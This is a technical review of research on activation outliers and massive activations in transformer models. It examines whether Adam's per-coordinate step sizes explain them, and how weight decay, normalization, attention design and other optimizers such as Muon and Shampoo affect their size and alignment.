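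Shampoo's large outliers are also hard to reconcile with the claim that rotated optimizers prevent outliers, especially since He and colleagues found that Adafactor in Shampoo's basis reduced them. The two groups used different architectures and versions of the optimizer. Vlassis and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate increased the ratio for every optimizer, so part of the difference between optimizers may come from their different optimal learning rates.

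## Outliers that the coordinate-wise account does not predict

Per-coordinate step sizes might explain why a large direction in the residual stream lies along an axis, but they do not explain why any direction is large. Kurtosis does not separate the two questions, because a rotation can lower it to about 3 without changing the vector's length. A vector with one huge entry is unusually long compared with the vectors of ordinary tokens, whatever the basis.

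### Size and alignment

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tracks the size and structure of outliers separately. It measures size by excess kurtosis, and structure by comparing the typical magnitude of the largest coordinate with that of the median coordinate. Rotating the stream would lower both measures, so neither can detect a large direction that lies off the axes.

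Other measurements could detect a large direction whatever its orientation. If it appears at a single token, that token's vector is much longer than the rest, and if all tokens share it, the mean square along it is unusually large.

Most of the experiments that changed the optimizer's basis reported kurtosis or the largest entry, both of which depend on the basis. OrthoAdam's largest activation was about the size one would expect if a large direction had survived off the axes, but that inference rests on one number. For models trained with SOAP, He and colleagues came closer to a direct measurement by recording the similarity between inputs, which doesn't depend on the basis. The similarity was high, so a large shared direction probably survived in those models but moved off the axes. It is unclear whether the same holds for the most extreme outliers.

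### Massive activations

An activation is commonly defined as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as periods and newlines, and their values are nearly the same for any text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through trained Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The fourth block writes the huge values into the residual stream, and the 62nd cancels them by writing the opposite values. Blocks in between typically add a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. So in a trained model, they do not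 build up through small additions by many layers to a shared coordinate, although layers might still reinforce one another during training.

The block that writes them acts as an amplifier for one direction. If $h$ is a token's normalized vector, the block's output in outlier coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is a unit vector that is nearly the same for all the outlier coordinates. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 stream coordinates, and normalization gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. A token whose vector points exactly along $s$ therefore receives $4096\lambda_k$, while one with a cosine of 0.1 to $s$ receives only $41\lambda_k$.

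The first token reaches this direction so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and training has shaped that map to turn the token's representation towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested.

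None of this depends on the axes. Let $\lambda$ be the vector of the numbers $\lambda_k$, so that the block writes $(s\cdot h)^2\lambda$ to the stream. Rotating the stream by $Q$ rotates $s$, $h$ and $\lambda$ together, so the block writes $(s\cdot h)^2Q\lambda$, which has the same length. The mechanism explains the size of massive activations, the tokens at which they occur and the fixed ratios between the affected coordinates, but not why only a few entries of $\lambda$ are large. Sun and colleagues point to the scarcity of coordinates with high gain, but that restates the question. Adam's separate step sizes could still help explain why so few entries are large.

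### What makes a long vector useful

Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, the tokens that heads attend to when no token is relevant. Once a few coordinates dominate a token's vector, normalization turns it into nearly the same vector every time, and heads can use that vector as a fixed default.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) attributes massive activations to the gradients in training. Gradients from the later tokens that attend to the first token add up there. Normalization weakens these gradients in proportion to the size of the first token's vector. Doubling a vector $x$ leaves its normalized version unchanged, so any given change in $x$ has half as much effect. A massive activation can therefore reduce the large gradients at the first token. When Chen, Lin and Yao weakened the gradients that pass through the value vectors, massive activations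 shrank substantially but the attention sinks remained.

In this explanation, only the vector's overall size matters. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this on a 51-million-parameter model by silencing its large coordinates one at a time. The gradient at the sink token rose as the token's root-mean-square size fell, and the product of the two stayed nearly constant whichever coordinate was silenced.

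They also enlarged the sink token's vector in two ways and resumed training. In one run they doubled the weights that write to the largest coordinate. In the other they scaled up the 16 largest coordinates together until the vector's RMS size had increased by the same amount. The first change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much as the second, but 300 steps of training removed 73% of the excess size in the first run and 71% in the second. Training seems to regulate the vector's length, largely regardless of how that length is divided among coordinates.

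### Birth, growth and competition

McClendon and colleagues trained models of 51 to 380 million parameters with AdamW and tracked massive activations throughout training. They also analysed saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Chance determines which coordinates become outliers. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest was coordinate 207 with one random seed and 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters had no coordinate in common among their three largest. In the version tracked most closely, the eventual three largest were already ahead of the rest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The variation between models fits Adam's equivariance under signed permutations, which rules out a built-in preference for any particular coordinate.

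Weight decay limits how large the outliers become. McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual decreasing schedule. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off without declining. Decay opposed growth in these experiments, although the paper's subtitle contains the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth".

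In further runs with decay coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4, the peak size $m$ was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ now stands for weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. This scaling would follow if AdamW's push on the responsible weights weakened as $c/m$, for some constant $c$, while decay pulled them back in proportion to $\lambda m$. The two balance when $m^2 = c/\lambda$.

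If the push weakens in this way, the weights should grow with the square root of the number of steps before the peak, and their measured size did. This counts against the simplest version of the steady-sign explanation, in which the largest weights grow in proportion to the number of steps. It also doesn't support the idea that large coordinates grow disproportionately fast. In the toy model of competing coordinates, a push of $c/m$ corresponds to $p = -1$, which would let small coordinates catch up. However, McClendon and colleagues caution that they fitted the law to one coordinate over time and that it may not hold across coordinates.

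To find out what keeps the outliers large, they compared the loss's push with the pull of decay. For the weights $w$ that write to a coordinate, with gradient $g$, the measure is

$$G = -\frac{w\cdot g}{\lVert w\rVert^2} ,$$

and the weights grow when $G$ exceeds $\lambda$. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, $G$ was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, far below the decay of 0.01. After they divided each gradient entry by an estimate of its root second moment, as Adam does, $G$ rose above 0.01 for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for random ones.

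So Adam's division appears to keep these outliers large. McClendon and colleagues take this as support for Elhage and colleagues' view that Adam aligns outliers with the axes, but their test doesn't show whether the choice of basis matters. Scalar-Adam's division would also amplify small gradients, without favouring any axes, and they did not compare the two optimizers.

In the last stage, the coordinates compete. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The coordinates that grew gained 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so their growth was more than a transfer from the others. The push $G$ was similar for large coordinates that stayed large and large coordinates that collapsed, so it did not predict the outcome.

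If only the vector's length mattered, concentrating it in three coordinates would work no better than spreading it over a thousand. The concentration is therefore the part of the outliers' life cycle that most needs an explanation involving the axes. Adam and the learned per-coordinate scales in LayerNorm are both candidates.

The tails of the weight distribution can follow a different pattern, growing and then shrinking during training. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports the excess kurtosis of a model's weights at 16 checkpoints. It rose from 1.2 to 27.9 by about step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 by step 143,000. It would not have fallen this way if Adam had steadily accumulated extreme weights. However, these figures come from a different study and describe weights, so they don't show what happened to that model's activations.

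### One optimizer, very different outliers

Sun and colleagues also trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. All the runs used AdamW, and the baseline was trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2 = 0.999$ instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
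| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| A gate for each attention head, based on the current token | 10.1 | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 |

The largest activation varies by a factor of more than 400, while perplexity barely changes in most rows. Adam depends on the axes in the same way in every run, so this dependence can't explain the differences and isn't enough on its own to produce very large activations.

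Attention and normalization have the clearest effects on outliers. With the extra normalization, attention sinks were almost as common as in the baseline, so heads can have a default token without massive activations. With a gate for each head, attention sinks and massive activations both nearly disappeared. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) likewise found kurtosis below 10 in several architectures with linear attention, compared with spikes above 30 in Qwen2.5, which uses softmax attention.

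DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so it depends on the standard basis in every forward pass, yet the model that used it had small outliers. Sign descent, which favours the corners of the cube, also depends on the standard basis without producing a few huge coordinates.

The $\beta_2$ result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that unusually long Adam steps create the outliers. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 allows much longer steps after a run of tiny gradients, but the largest activation halved. That model also trained worse, which may partly explain the drop.

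According to McClendon and colleagues, Ahmadian and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that outlier dimensions are sensitive to pretraining conditions and are not an inherent product of model size. The later evidence is strongest for weight decay, which limited massive activations in both sets of experiments. Dropout may also matter. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), another version of He and colleagues' paper, describes a gated-attention model that developed outliers when they removed dropout and used a large learning rate, but combining these changes doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Elhage and colleagues found little sign that rounding errors from the number format caused the outliers in their model.

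### Outliers without per-coordinate step sizes

An equivariant optimizer may not be enough to prevent large outliers. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on eight tasks. They reported that Muon, which is equivariant, gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four tasks, higher on two and about the same on two.

That comparison is invalid because the training software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW, as Sander and colleagues explain in a correction notice. The figures still show that small differences in kurtosis need not come from the optimizer. Activation kurtosis lay between 148 and 162 in every case, and it differed by up to 2.6 between the supposed optimizers even though both were AdamW.

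Even a correct version of this test would have been weak. The weights' kurtosis was 4.60 in every model, because LoRA makes only a small, low-rank change to a network that already has outliers. Also, an equivariant optimizer gives the trained network a random orientation only if the starting point has one. A model pretrained with Adam starts with outliers on the axes, and equivariance gives no reason to expect Muon to rotate them off.

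Models that Muon trained from the beginning are more informative. The all-Muon model of Park and colleagues still had large outliers, although its per-coordinate normalization scales may explain them. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares activations from Muon-trained and AdamW-trained models by the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2} .$$

This ratio is 1 when all entries have the same size, about 0.80 for a Gaussian vector, and close to zero when one entry dominates. It was much lower with AdamW than with Muon, especially for the inputs to layers. Muon therefore spreads activations more evenly over the coordinates, as the coordinate-wise account would suggest. But because the ratio depends on the basis, it cannot show whether Muon also shrinks activations along the directions where they are large.

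Shampoo is the most awkward case, because it produced larger outliers than AdamW in the experiments of Vlassis and colleagues. However, they measured outliers at the end of the network, where massive activations have usually disappeared. Their architecture also normalizes queries and keys and moves each block's normalization, and similar changes nearly eliminated massive activations in the runs of Sun and colleagues. The result is therefore good evidence that an equivariant update rule doesn't guarantee small ordinary outliers, but it provides little evidence about massive activations.

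### Is their size an artifact of optimization?

A defender of the coordinate-wise account could reply that Adam explains the size of outliers as well as their alignment. In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions of a weight matrix's largest singular values carry useful information, but that the extreme size of those values is mostly an artifact of AdamW.

Chavan and colleagues studied CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image encoders with the same architecture and progressively more pretraining. Outliers grew from each model to the next. To trace them, the researchers split the largest activation in a layer into contributions from the singular directions of the layer's weight matrix. The top three directions supplied 19% of the total absolute contribution in CLIP's ninth layer and 99% in SigLIP2's ninth layer, but only 6% in SigLIP2's first layer.

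Compared with AdamW alone, fine-tuning SigLIP2 with AdamW and a penalty on the largest singular values reduced the largest activation in the ninth layer from 1,166 to 615 and the largest singular value from 7.9 to 3.9. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 85.0%. The outliers remained large after fine-tuning with Muon instead, as one would expect from a model that already had them.

These results are good evidence that a model does not need such large outliers, but that does not show which part of training produces them. In Sun and colleagues' runs, several changes to normalization and attention also shrank massive activations without raising perplexity. But all of those runs used AdamW, and Sun and colleagues call massive activations an artifact of the architecture.

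The case against AdamW in particular is weaker. The three encoders differ in training data and objectives as well as training length. Longer training with AdamW also does not always produce larger outliers. In the more controlled comparison, doubling the number of training tokens halved the largest activation, and McClendon and colleagues saw massive activations rise and then decline.

Chavan and colleagues also cite the rotation experiments of Elhage and colleagues as proof that outliers can disappear without harming the model. Those experiments measured outliers along coordinates, so they could have missed a large direction that wasn't aligned with any axis. A preference for one basis also can't by itself explain large singular values, because they don't depend on the basis.

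Many of their measurements come from the output of the first matrix in a feed-forward layer. An entrywise nonlinearity directly follows that matrix, which makes the coordinate axes special there under any optimizer. Testing whether AdamW is responsible for the size of the outliers in the residual stream would require pretraining the same transformer with Adam and with scalar-Adam, then comparing the length of the first token's vector.
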